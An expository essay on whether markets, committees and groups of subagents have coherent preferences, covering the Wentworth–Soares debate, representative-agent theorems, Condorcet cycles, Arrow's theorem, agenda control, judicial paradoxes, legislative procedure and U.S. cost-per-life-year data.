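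An observer could work out who is rich from the prices in this example, but that isn't always possible. Here, a pepper trades for about two mushrooms when Alice owns nearly everything and for about half a mushroom when Bob does. Suppose instead that a third trader, Carol, has the utility ln p + ln m and owns all 100 of each, or that Alice and Bob are equally wealthy, with Alice holding two thirds of the peppers and Bob two thirds of the mushrooms. In both cases, a pepper trades for exactly one mushroom. If an outsider then offers 160 peppers for 60 mushrooms, Carol accepts, because ln 2.6 + ln 0.4 is about +0.04. Alice and Bob refuse, because with 260 peppers they would need about 42.5 mushrooms between them for neither to be worse off, and they would have only 40.

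A market also can't move from one distribution of wealth to another just because the second is better overall. Anyone who stood to lose would refuse, so the market has no preference between the two. Wentworth saw no reason for competition to remove such gaps in preference. Competition punishes systems that others can drain of money, and path dependence alone doesn't make that possible. He concluded that a committee of maximisers could replace a single maximiser in most models of capable systems, including models of the human mind.

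### Sure losses and sure gains

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, disagreed. Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, reconstructed their argument in his own words, and Wentworth said that it did not importantly misrepresent him. (The dialogue's own example of hidden wealth contains an error in a derivative. With the correct holdings, both traders refuse the offer, but the figures for Alice and Bob above make the point he intended.)

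The dispute depends on the difference between two standards that writers on coherence often conflate. A system meets the weaker standard if nobody can pump resources out of it. It meets the stronger standard if it also never passes up a sure gain. For example, an agent fails the stronger standard if it refuses both to trade a mushroom for a pepper and to trade a pepper for two mushrooms, because making both trades would leave it one mushroom ahead. Wentworth held that markets meet the weaker standard but fail the stronger one, and that only the stronger one implies a utility function.

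Soares first replied that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. A market can reasonably care who receives the peppers, so an observer should describe its preferences over complete assignments of goods to people. The hidden state then becomes part of the outcome. Wentworth answered that the market would still pass up sure gains, and described two offers:

| Offer | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
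| First | Loses 1 pepper | Gains 2 mushrooms |
| Second | Gains 3 peppers | Loses 2 mushrooms |
| Both together | Gains 2 peppers | No change |

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so the market refuses two trades that would together have earned it two peppers.

Soares answered that intelligent traders would accept both offers, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper and each would be one pepper ahead. He thought they would fight to establish a channel for such side deals if they didn't already have one. Even without a channel, they could agree in advance. Suppose they know the market will receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If both promise to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain about half a million dollars.

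These deals depend on trust or enforcement. After the first pepper offer, Bob has two extra mushrooms, and he may prefer to keep them rather than end up with a single pepper. Alice should therefore agree to the first offer only if something will hold Bob to the second. Soares assumed that sufficiently capable agents would find a way to bind themselves to such deals.

Wentworth pointed out that this argument won't make the pancreas and the thalamus start trading energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but said it is no coincidence that AI threatens humanity and pancreases don't. Wentworth later wrote that the argument was correct at least for markets of highly intelligent agents, and that this was a big change in his view. He remained unsure about markets of weaker agents, because an AI system might begin as a market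 of weak parts and grow more intelligent without those parts becoming capable enough to make these deals. He added that he wouldn't necessarily want to improve his own mind by making each part of it a better negotiator.

### A contract that completes the group's preferences

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) generalized Soares's reply. Wentworth returned to the subject because Thornley's shutdown proposal would fail if AI systems had a reason to complete their preferences.

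The essay's example has John and David sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Sometimes somebody offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As with the album and the two eggs, anchovy can't be exactly as good as both other toppings, because both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness, meaning that the group prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them.

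Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Whether both men gain depends on how often each swap comes up.

Suppose they will face one of two situations. In the first they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, and in the second they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. If the situations are equally likely, both men gain from the contract. If the second is three times as likely as the first, David gives up anchovy too often and loses. They can fix this by drawing a random number when they sign, so that David's promise takes effect with probability one third.

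| Chance of each situation | Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50%, 50% | Both promises | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 25%, 75% | None | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 25%, 75% | Both promises | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 25%, 75% | David's promise at one third | 0% | 75% | 25% | 1.5 | 2.75 |

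In the last row, the chance of anchovy is the same as without a contract, and the chance of mushroom has become a chance of pepperoni, which both men prefer to mushroom.

The general argument has the same structure:

1. Take any three options that show strong incompleteness. Let both promises take effect for certain, and see whether the third option, here anchovy, becomes more or less common than before.
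2. If it becomes more common, weaken the promise that leads to it. If it becomes less common, weaken the promise that leads away from it. The frequency changes smoothly with the probabilities, so some setting restores it exactly.
3. The contract then has only one effect, which is to replace a worse option with a better one some of the time. Every member should want to sign.
4. If the preferences contain no strong incompleteness, the unranked options fall into separate groups, and the agent ranks every option in one group above every option in the next. Numbering the groups gives a utility function.
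5. A system without a utility function therefore always has a further contract worth signing. It can stop only when it has one, unless bargaining breaks down.

This utility function ranks definite outcomes. Expected utility maximisation also requires the independence axiom, as a reader observed, and the proof doesn't address it.

Wentworth and Lorell listed several weaknesses in their own argument. John and David ignore the future when they consider a swap, but plan carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell thought this was odd in a person but realistic where a designer, evolution or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance. The members must also agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. If they expect to accept a bad topping now to trade it for a better one later, the contract has to cover the value of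 each topping at each moment, and that value changes as time runs out.

Another reader pointed out that a random contract can still miss gains. If David's promise takes effect only a third of the time, a group that has mushroom and is offered anchovy, then pepperoni, will complete both swaps only a third of the time. The reply was that the proof requires only some contract that improves on having none, and that the members are free to find a better one.

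### Two equally likely pumps

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of handling preference gaps, vetoing any swap that some member dislikes. He had already pointed out that this policy fails in the sweetening pump. An agent that follows the Caprice rule and can see that pepperoni will follow anchovy makes the first swap without a contract.

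An agent that can't look ahead may miss a gain, but it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The contract helps only if somebody with foresight sets the preferences of an agent that lacks it. Thornley found this result interesting but different from the coherence argument that advanced agents will notice their own losses and correct themselves.

He then argued that even a designer with foresight may have nothing to gain. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B and is equally likely to face either of two pumps. In one, taking B would later allow it to swap B for A+, so taking A is the mistake. In the other, taking A would later allow it to swap A for B+, so taking B is the mistake. If the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of making a mistake is

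0.5p + 0.5(1−p) = 0.5

The risk stays at 0.5 whether the designer commits the agent to A or to B. If the first pump had a probability of 0.6, committing to B would reduce the risk to 0.4 but also rule out getting B+. To reduce the risk further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, which would let it avoid both pumps while keeping the gaps in its preferences.

Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers it will receive. When somebody offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Wentworth thought small examples were flawed because they give most trades no chance of happening. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat anchovy as a gamble over everything that might follow, and may have no preference between that gamble and what it already has. For example, someone might be unable to choose between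 a career in accounting and a gamble that will probably lead to a career in music but has a small chance of leading to a slightly better-paid accounting job.

This seems a reasonable attitude to careers. But an agent with gaps in its preferences will sometimes end up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, and feel no need to prevent it. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether one judges the agent by its own preferences when it chose or by results an onlooker could have predicted.

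Another commenter objected that many choices are irreversible. Under the pizza contract, John accepts anchovy because the group may later move on to pepperoni. Suppose instead that David is dead and John is in prison. The equivalent contract would move them to a state where John is dead and David is alive, and then to one where David is dead again and John is free. Both moves require bringing someone back to life. Wentworth's side then made a small concession, that when a swap has no chance of happening, the group gains nothing by ranking the options and is merely indifferent to doing so.

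The commenter also imagined both men dying on a desert island, where a boat with room for only one of them might arrive. They might agree to toss a coin, but the loser would have no reason to respect the result, and the commenter expected one of them to kill the other instead. Less extreme versions are common in politics. If a city demolishes a neighbourhood to build a motorway, it can pay the residents but can't return the neighbourhood to them when the next decision goes their way.

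### What economists have proved about representative agents

Economists say a population has a representative agent if a single imaginary consumer would behave as the whole population does. *Why Not Subagents?* treats it as close to a consensus among economists that real markets have no such agent. The theorems about representative agents give a more mixed picture because they have different requirements.

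In the 1950s W. M. Gorman asked when total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided. This requires an extra dollar to have the same effect on demand whoever receives it. If Alice spends two thirds of her income on peppers and Bob spends one third of his, moving a dollar from Bob to Alice increases demand for peppers, so the pair has no representative agent in Gorman's sense. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) notes that Giovanni Antonelli had obtained a similar impossibility result in 1886.

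The answer changes if each person's share of total income is fixed. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, study people with homothetic preferences, which means that at given prices a person buys goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor. Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that any such population behaves like a single consumer. If Alice receives a share s of the income, the consumer who represents her and Bob spends this fraction of the total on peppers:

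(2/3)s + (1/3)(1−s) = (1+s)/3

For any fixed distribution of income, this market responds to prices exactly as a utility maximiser would, but the utility function changes when the distribution does.

The match holds for purchases at market prices but not for welfare. With equal incomes, Alice and Bob together buy exactly what Carol would buy with the same total income, yet they refused a large offer that she accepted. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev describe a tariff that hurts the representative consumer as much as losing half its income would, although the actual population might gain from it. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a positive representative consumer, which only has to predict total demand, from a normative one, which must also track the population's average welfare. A positive representative consumer can exist under much weaker conditions than Gorman's, but its welfare may not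 track the population's.

The most quotable negative result comes from Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*. They consider people whose utility functions V belong to the same family and differ in some characteristic a, such as patience or aversion to risk. A representative agent must belong to that family too, with some characteristic ā of its own. If xᵢ is what person i receives and the weights λᵢ add up to one, the definition requires that for every allocation

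λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā)

They prove that this is possible only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), which means that each extra unit of a good is worth the same no matter how much a person already has. Economists almost never assume such utilities, and logarithmic utilities like Alice's and Bob's don't have this form.

But the theorem doesn't show that a group lacks a utility function. When everyone gets the same outcome, a weighted sum of the members' utilities is a utility function, even if it belongs to a different family from theirs. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay was 90% sure that economists don't use "representative agent" to ask whether a market has any complete ranking.

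Other results come closer to Soares's side deals. *Empirical Welfare Economics* finds that a representative consumer exists quite generally once an efficient rule determines how much income each person gets. The standard example is a household that pools its income and spends it for its members' joint benefit. In *New York Times on HANK, and questions*, Cochrane (2023) explains the version macroeconomists rely on. If people can insure against every risk, including losing their jobs, the economy behaves as if it contained one consumer, however much people differ. Economists call markets that allow this "complete", and Wentworth and Lorell's alternative title for their essay was "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

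Nobody can buy insurance against every risk. Cochrane writes that without such insurance a representative agent still exists but "cares about distributions", so a model has to keep track of who has what. He reports an estimate that imperfect risk sharing accounts for only about 7% of fluctuations in output on average. One of the economists behind the estimate added that imperfect risk sharing accounted for about a quarter of the fall in output during the Great Recession. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) models an economy in which people can't fully insure themselves and must either take a job or not work at all. Explaining that economy's total employment, consumption and wages as the choices of one household required giving the household an unstable utility function or one with an implausible shape.

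A utility function can therefore approximate an economy well in ordinary years and poorly in a crisis, when the distribution of losses matters most. These theorems do not establish whether real markets have a complete ranking of outcomes.

### Contracts and vetoes in real institutions

Wentworth and Lorell asked economists who deny that markets have a representative agent, "why ain't you rich yet?" If a contract would capture gains that a group is missing, somebody could design it and charge for it. Wentworth expected the product to look like insurance. A reader suggested offering a deal to homeowners in the San Francisco Bay Area who veto one another's building projects, in which each would drop their vetoes with a carefully chosen probability.

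Another possible answer is that the contracts aren't worth making. One obstacle is private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit them both, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every mutually beneficial sale takes place. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the best possible arrangement, they trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least $25, so they miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales and 16% of the total gain. Each has a reason to misstate how much the deal is worth, and intelligence doesn't remove that reason. John and David would have the same reason to lie, since each could ask for better odds by exaggerating his dislike of the other's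 topping.

More vetoes make agreement harder. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, a group of two will agree about 90% of the time, and a group of twenty only about 36% of the time. A member who knows that everyone else has agreed can also hold out for a large share of the gain.

Many institutions forbid the payments that would settle disagreements between their members. Alice can give Bob a pepper, but a legislator who pays another for a vote commits a crime. Legislators can trade support on one bill for support on another, but this works only when each controls something the other wants and the first to vote trusts the second. Members may also dislike the bargaining itself, as one commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay noted, in which case a contract that improves outcomes can still leave them worse off. A government is also unlikely to tell voters that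 it tossed a coin to decide which of two ministries would give way.

The parliament of Poland–Lithuania shows how long a group can keep missing gains. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Deputies did take side payments, but some of these came from foreign powers that paid for vetoes to keep the country weak. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. Soares could fairly point out that a state that kept missing gains lost to its rivals. But the pressure to fix the problem took well over a century to have any effect, and outsiders profited from working against reform.

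Government bonds are a more encouraging case for Wentworth and Lorell. Bonds issued under New York law used to require every holder's consent before a government could change the payment terms, so a few holders could refuse a settlement that the rest wanted and hold out for full payment. After 2003, most new bonds allowed a large majority, often three quarters, to change the terms for everyone. Investors accept this rule when they buy the bond, before they know who will want to hold out, much as John and David sign before they know which pizza they will be offered. The contract is standard, courts enforce it, and everyone measures gains in money. Few legislatures or ministries can match these conditions. The new rule also replaces unanimity with voting, which can give a group preference cycles that a unanimity committee never has.

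## Majority cycles in committees, courts and elections

A group that votes by majority can have a preference cycle even when none of its members does. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this in 1785. Three people are enough to produce such a cycle. Suppose Dee ranks three options A, B, C, Eli ranks them B, C, A, and Fay ranks them C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B (Dee and Fay), B to C (Dee and Eli), and C to A (Eli and Fay), each by two votes to one.

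An agenda setter, who decides what the group votes on and in what order, can turn this cycle into a money pump. The committee starts with A. Every member pays a dollar for each change that passes, and values any move up their own ranking at more than a dollar.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour | Against | Each member has paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace A with C | Eli, Fay | Dee | $1 |
| 2 | Replace C with B | Dee, Eli | Fay | $2 |
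| 3 | Replace B with A | Dee, Fay | Eli | $3 |

The committee is back at A, and each member has three dollars less. All three prefer where they began, although each voted for two of the three changes. If changes had required unanimity, Dee would have vetoed the first one and the committee would have stayed at A.

The members could also escape by looking ahead, if they knew one another's rankings and which votes were coming. They would see that replacing C with B leads back to A. Eli and Fay both prefer C to A, so they would vote to stay at C. The committee would then have paid one fee for a change that two of its members wanted.

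### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on members' rankings can solve it in general. If a finite group of at least two people must rank at least three options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of complete and transitive rankings that the members might have.
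- The group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If every member prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group adopts whatever the others want.

Majority voting on pairs can violate transitivity. A unanimity committee satisfies transitivity but not completeness. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, violates independence. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, give an example in which 60% of voters rank three candidates A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, every hundred voters give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40, so B wins. If C withdraws, A beats B by 60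 votes to 40, though no voter has changed their ranking of A and B.

Arrow's theorem allows that a group can still happen to have consistent preferences. If voters and candidates can all be placed on a line from left to right, and each voter prefers candidates who are closer, majority preferences contain no cycle. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A group that could measure its members' utilities on a common scale and add them up would have a utility function, but ballots don't contain the information needed to do this.

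### What an agenda setter can reach

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied groups that decide several things at once, such as how much to spend on roads and how much on schools. Each member has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. In each majority vote, members back whichever option they like better, without anticipating later votes. McKelvey proved that if every option loses to some other, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. With two or more issues, an unbeaten option exists only when the members' ideals balance exactly around it.

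McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider class of preferences. It is enough that each member has a continuous utility function and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. An agenda setter can then reach virtually any option, even one that every member likes less than another. Sharing out money shows how quickly this can happen, if each member cares only about their own share:

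| Proposal | Dee | Eli | Fay | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $30 | $30 | – |
| 1 | $35 | $35 | $0 | Dee, Eli |
| 2 | $0 | $36 | $1 | Eli, Fay |
| 3 | $1 | $0 | $2 | Dee, Fay |

After three majority votes, $87 of the original $90 has gone and everyone is worse off.

A real chair would struggle to do this. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, showed that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' ideal points than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end near the centre. They use the yolk, which is the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has no more than half of the members' ideal points strictly on either side of it. A single vote can move the outcome further from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. Suppose three villages, each a kilometre from the other two, are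 choosing a site for a hospital, and each wants it as close as possible. The yolk's radius is about 0.29 kilometres, so moving the site from the centre to a field ten kilometres away would take at least 18 votes. The villagers would presumably notice that the site was moving away from them.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested agenda control on a large flying club to which they belonged. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how the club chose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong and conflicting opinions about which was best. The club was to make the final choice by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine helped write the agenda and arranged its questions to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

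Plott and Levine then set up committees in the laboratory, gave the members preferences by paying them according to the option the committee chose, and varied the agenda. Each question on an agenda divided the remaining options into two sets. They assumed that each member would vote for the set containing their favourite option, against the set containing their least favourite, or for the set with the higher average value to them. Committees with the same preferences chose different options under different agendas, usually the ones this model predicted. Plott and Levine added that nobody yet knew under what circumstances an agenda has so much influence.

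An agenda can have this influence even without a cycle. Suppose a club of five must choose a fleet of small planes, large planes or a mix of both. Two members rank the options small, mixed, large, two rank them large, mixed, small, and one ranks them mixed, small, large. The mixed fleet beats each of the others by three votes to two, and small beats large, so the majority's preferences are consistent. But if the chair first asks whether all the planes should be the same size, and members vote for the answer that keeps their favourite available, four of the five will say yes. The club then chooses small planes over large ones. If the chair first asks whether to buy any large planes, three members say yes and the club ends up with the mixed fleet. The flying club's decision therefore shows that procedure matters, but it is poor evidence that the club had a preference cycle.

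Members can also organise against a chair or cooperate with one. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote in sequence on proposals they knew in advance. Members' vote trading favoured the early proposals, even when a chair had chosen the order for personal advantage. Members did little to punish such chairs, who returned favours more often than other members did.

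### How often cycles occur

The political scientist William Riker, who wrote *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), believed that cycles are almost everywhere. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* (2014), Riker thought people rarely see cycles because they rarely have reliable information about voters' full rankings. Riker relied partly on probability calculations. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, three voters have a 5.6% chance of producing a cycle, and a very large electorate has a chance of about 8.8%. As the number of options grows, the chance that none of them beats all the others approaches 100%.

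Voters' rankings are far from random. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which more than 400,000 people had rated parties or candidates. They looked for a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle instead of a winner, and that cycle disappeared once they weighted the sample to correct for groups of voters it had missed. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five, whereas random rankings would have produced roughly 700.

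They attribute this to ideology. Voters seldom put a centrist party last, so a party in the middle usually beats its rivals on both sides. Even close results rarely produce a cycle. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents in a sample of 938, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by eight. A cycle would most easily have arisen if both results had been reversed. But only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the order that favours both reversals.

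Ranked ballots are better evidence than surveys, because they record voters' actual choices. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, collected thousands of them:

| Elections or polls | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ranked-choice | 538 | 2 |
| Scotland, local councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australia, state and mayoral | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 26% |

The online polls have many more options per voter. Those with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, and with so few voters, ties can also prevent any option from winning. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which covers rankings from sport as well as politics, separates ties from cycles. In 86% of its cases, one option beat every other, and in another 8%, an option tied with some but lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least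 one other, which is possible only if there is a cycle. For rankings of cities, that figure was 35%.

One of the two American cases is a 2021 election for Minneapolis city council. The ballots show that Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Worlobah won the seat because the rules had eliminated Gordon before the final round. In a school board election in Oakland the following year, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the seat.

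Legislatures are harder to study because members vote on one pair of options at a time and never submit a ranking. One of Riker's best-known examples was a 1956 bill to provide federal money for building schools. The House of Representatives adopted an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools, then rejected the amended bill. Riker inferred that a majority would have preferred the original bill to no bill, which would complete a cycle. The House never voted on that pair, so the cycle depends on his guess about how members would have voted.

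In *Democracy Defended*, the political theorist Gerry Mackie went through Riker's examples and judged every one mistaken. He concluded that cycles have no practical importance and that almost every published example of a political cycle had been refuted. *Other cycles debunked* (Mackie 2009) deals with the remaining claims, including one about the Revenue Act of 1932. An earlier writer had argued that a majority of the House opposed each of three possible taxes, on sales, income and particular goods. Mackie pointed out that a majority had voted for the tax on particular goods.

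Ingham (2013) replied that Mackie greatly overstates the case against Riker. *Public Choice Defended*, a law review article, objected that Mackie had misdescribed the theory he attacked. When the theory's supporters call majority rule incoherent, they usually mean that it is unstable among outcomes that could each win a majority, not that it is as arbitrary as a dictator.

For elections, the newer counts support Mackie, although Minneapolis and Oakland had real cycles, recorded directly in the ballots. Neither side has comparable evidence about legislatures, but there is reason to expect more cycles there. Voters in national elections mostly line up from left to right, whereas legislators also decide how to divide money. When three or more people who care only about their own shares divide a fixed sum by majority vote, some majority can always get more by taking from the rest. A parliament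 could therefore have consistent preferences about ideology and cyclic ones about its budget. Critics who use institutions to challenge the coherence argument would have a stronger case with budgets than with national elections.

### Inconsistent judgements in courts

Courts have a related problem with judgements about what is true. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court reviewed the murder conviction of a man who had confessed to a fellow prisoner, a paid informant who had offered to protect him from other inmates. A majority of the justices held that he should have a new trial only if the confession was coerced and its use at trial was not harmless, meaning that it might have affected the verdict.

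| Justices | Was it coerced? | Might it have affected the verdict? | New trial, on their own views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | No | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | No | No |
| Souter | No | No view | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–3 | No, 5–4 |

Each justice's views were consistent, but the majority's answers to the first two questions required a new trial and its answer to the last ruled one out. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Kennedy disagreed with the majority's finding of coercion but accepted it so that the Arizona courts would have a clear instruction, which resolved the paradox and gave Fulminante a new trial.

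In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true. Even if each member's judgements are complete and consistent, no rule that meets three conditions can always give the group complete and consistent judgements. The rule must work for every combination of such individual judgements, give every member equal weight, and settle each claim only from the members' judgements on that claim, in the same way for all claims.

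A court can avoid this problem by voting on the separate claims and deriving the result from them, or by voting on the result without requiring the majority to share any reasons. These methods would have led to opposite results for Fulminante. Precedent makes the choice harder to control, because a court that settles the two underlying claims in separate cases years apart may later be bound to a conclusion that most of its judges reject.

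### How procedure stops the pump

In 1981 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast offered an explanation of why legislatures don't keep moving from one policy to another, as McKelvey's theorem suggests they could. Legislatures restrict which proposals can come to a vote, and an option is stable if no proposal the rules allow can beat it. Suppose Dee, Eli and Fay now set spending on roads and schools, in millions of dollars, and each wants both figures as close as possible to their own ideal.

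| | Roads | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Dee's ideal | 4 | 16 |
| Eli's ideal | 10 | 2 |
| Fay's ideal | 18 | 12 |
| Current law | 10 | 12 |
| Proposed package | 8 | 11 |

The package passes because Dee and Eli both prefer it to the current law. On a graph of the two budgets, it is closer to each of their ideals, at 6.4 units from Dee's instead of 7.2 and 9.2 from Eli's instead of 10. But if the rules require separate votes on roads and schools, both changes fail, because only Dee wants to spend less on roads and only Eli wants to spend less on schools. The current law already sets each budget at the median of the members' preferred amounts, so no change to one budget alone can pass.

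Committees of the US Congress add another restriction, because a bill usually reaches the whole chamber only if the committee responsible for its subject lets it through. This gatekeeping gives a few members something like a veto. Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, later argued that gatekeeping and the right to make proposals alone can't explain committees' power, because other members can force a bill out of committee with a petition and amend it afterwards. Shepsle and Weingast put more weight on the end of the process, when negotiators drawn largely from the committees reconcile the two chambers' versions of a bill, and each chamber must accept or reject the result as a whole.

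Many assemblies also limit second attempts to pass a motion. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, which many American associations follow, members can't propose a defeated motion again in the same session, and only someone who voted on the winning side can ask to reconsider it. If Dee, Eli and Fay treat A as defeated once C has replaced it, the third vote in their money pump is out of order. They end with B, which Eli likes best, and have paid two dollars each.

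Such a rule keeps a group from cycling, but it would not have saved the $90, since none of the three proposals repeated an earlier one. A final vote between the last proposal and the status quo would have saved it. Congress and many other legislatures amend a bill first and then vote on whether to pass it. All three members would vote no if offered $1, $0 and $2 in place of $30 each.

This final vote resembles Thornley's policy for an agent with incomplete preferences, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Neither Thornley nor Shepsle and Weingast make the comparison, and it is inexact. The final vote compares the result only with the status quo, so a legislature may pass a bill that everyone likes less than a version it rejected earlier. Thornley's guarantee that the policy never requires a choice against a preference also assumes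 transitivity. In a cycle of three options, each is worse than one of the others, so an agent that has turned down two can't take the third without violating the policy. A legislature doesn't face this difficulty because its rules end the voting. An agent that follows Thornley's policy must also know its own preferences, whereas a legislature can hold its final vote without anyone knowing the majority's preferences in advance.

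Riker objected to explanations of this kind because members also choose the rules. A majority that dislikes an outcome can change the rule that produced it, and the cycle may reappear as a dispute about procedure. Some rules guard against this by requiring more than a majority to set them aside. The House of Representatives needs two thirds to suspend its rules and pass a bill. But it adopts its rules by simple majority at the start of each Congress, and a motion that fails in one session can return in the next. Procedure therefore slows cycles more reliably than it ends them. Slowing them is still considerable protection, because most money pumps need many quick trades.

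Suppose Dee, Eli and Fay, with their original rankings, vote between the two options not in force and then between the winner and the status quo. If A is in force, B beats C and then loses to A. If B is in force, C beats A and then loses to B, and if C is in force, A beats B and then loses to C. The committee therefore keeps whichever option it already has, and nobody can charge it for moving around the cycle. No utility function over the three options would lead it to do this unless it valued them equally, and then a small improvement to one option would make the committee choose that option. Omohundro expected systems to escape exploitation by repairing their preferences, but this committee escapes it through the order in which it votes, while its majority preferences remain cyclic.

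## Field records of costly inconsistency in governments and firms

Preference cycles are hard to find in voting records, and a group whose votes form a cycle may lose nothing by it. Spending records are a better place to look for losses because they show both what an organisation paid and what it got. Researchers have found large losses in American spending on health and safety, in conglomerates' investments, and in planning for nuclear war. These losses could also come from mistakes or from disagreement between the people in charge, so attributing any of them to inconsistent preferences requires a separate argument.

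### What Americans pay for a year of life

In the early 1990s Tammy Tengs, a doctoral student at Harvard, and her colleagues gathered published estimates of the cost of preventing early deaths in the United States. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) covers 587 measures, from vaccinations to airplane safety. They divided each measure's net cost by the number of years of life it saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

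| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

A government that wants to save as many years of life as it can with a fixed budget should set a maximum price per year of life, adopt every measure that costs less, and reject every measure that costs more. If it pays a price a under one measure and refuses to pay a lower price b under another, each dollar it moves from the first measure to the second gains 1/b − 1/a years of life.

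In a 1997 summary for NCPA, a free-market think tank, Tengs described federal decisions that no single maximum price per year of life saved could explain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule on benzene from waste operations that cost $19 million per year of life saved. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration considered but didn't adopt a standard for working practices in electricity generation that would have cost $59,000 per year of life saved. At those rates, $1 million would save about 19 days of life under the benzene rule and 17 years under the electricity standard.

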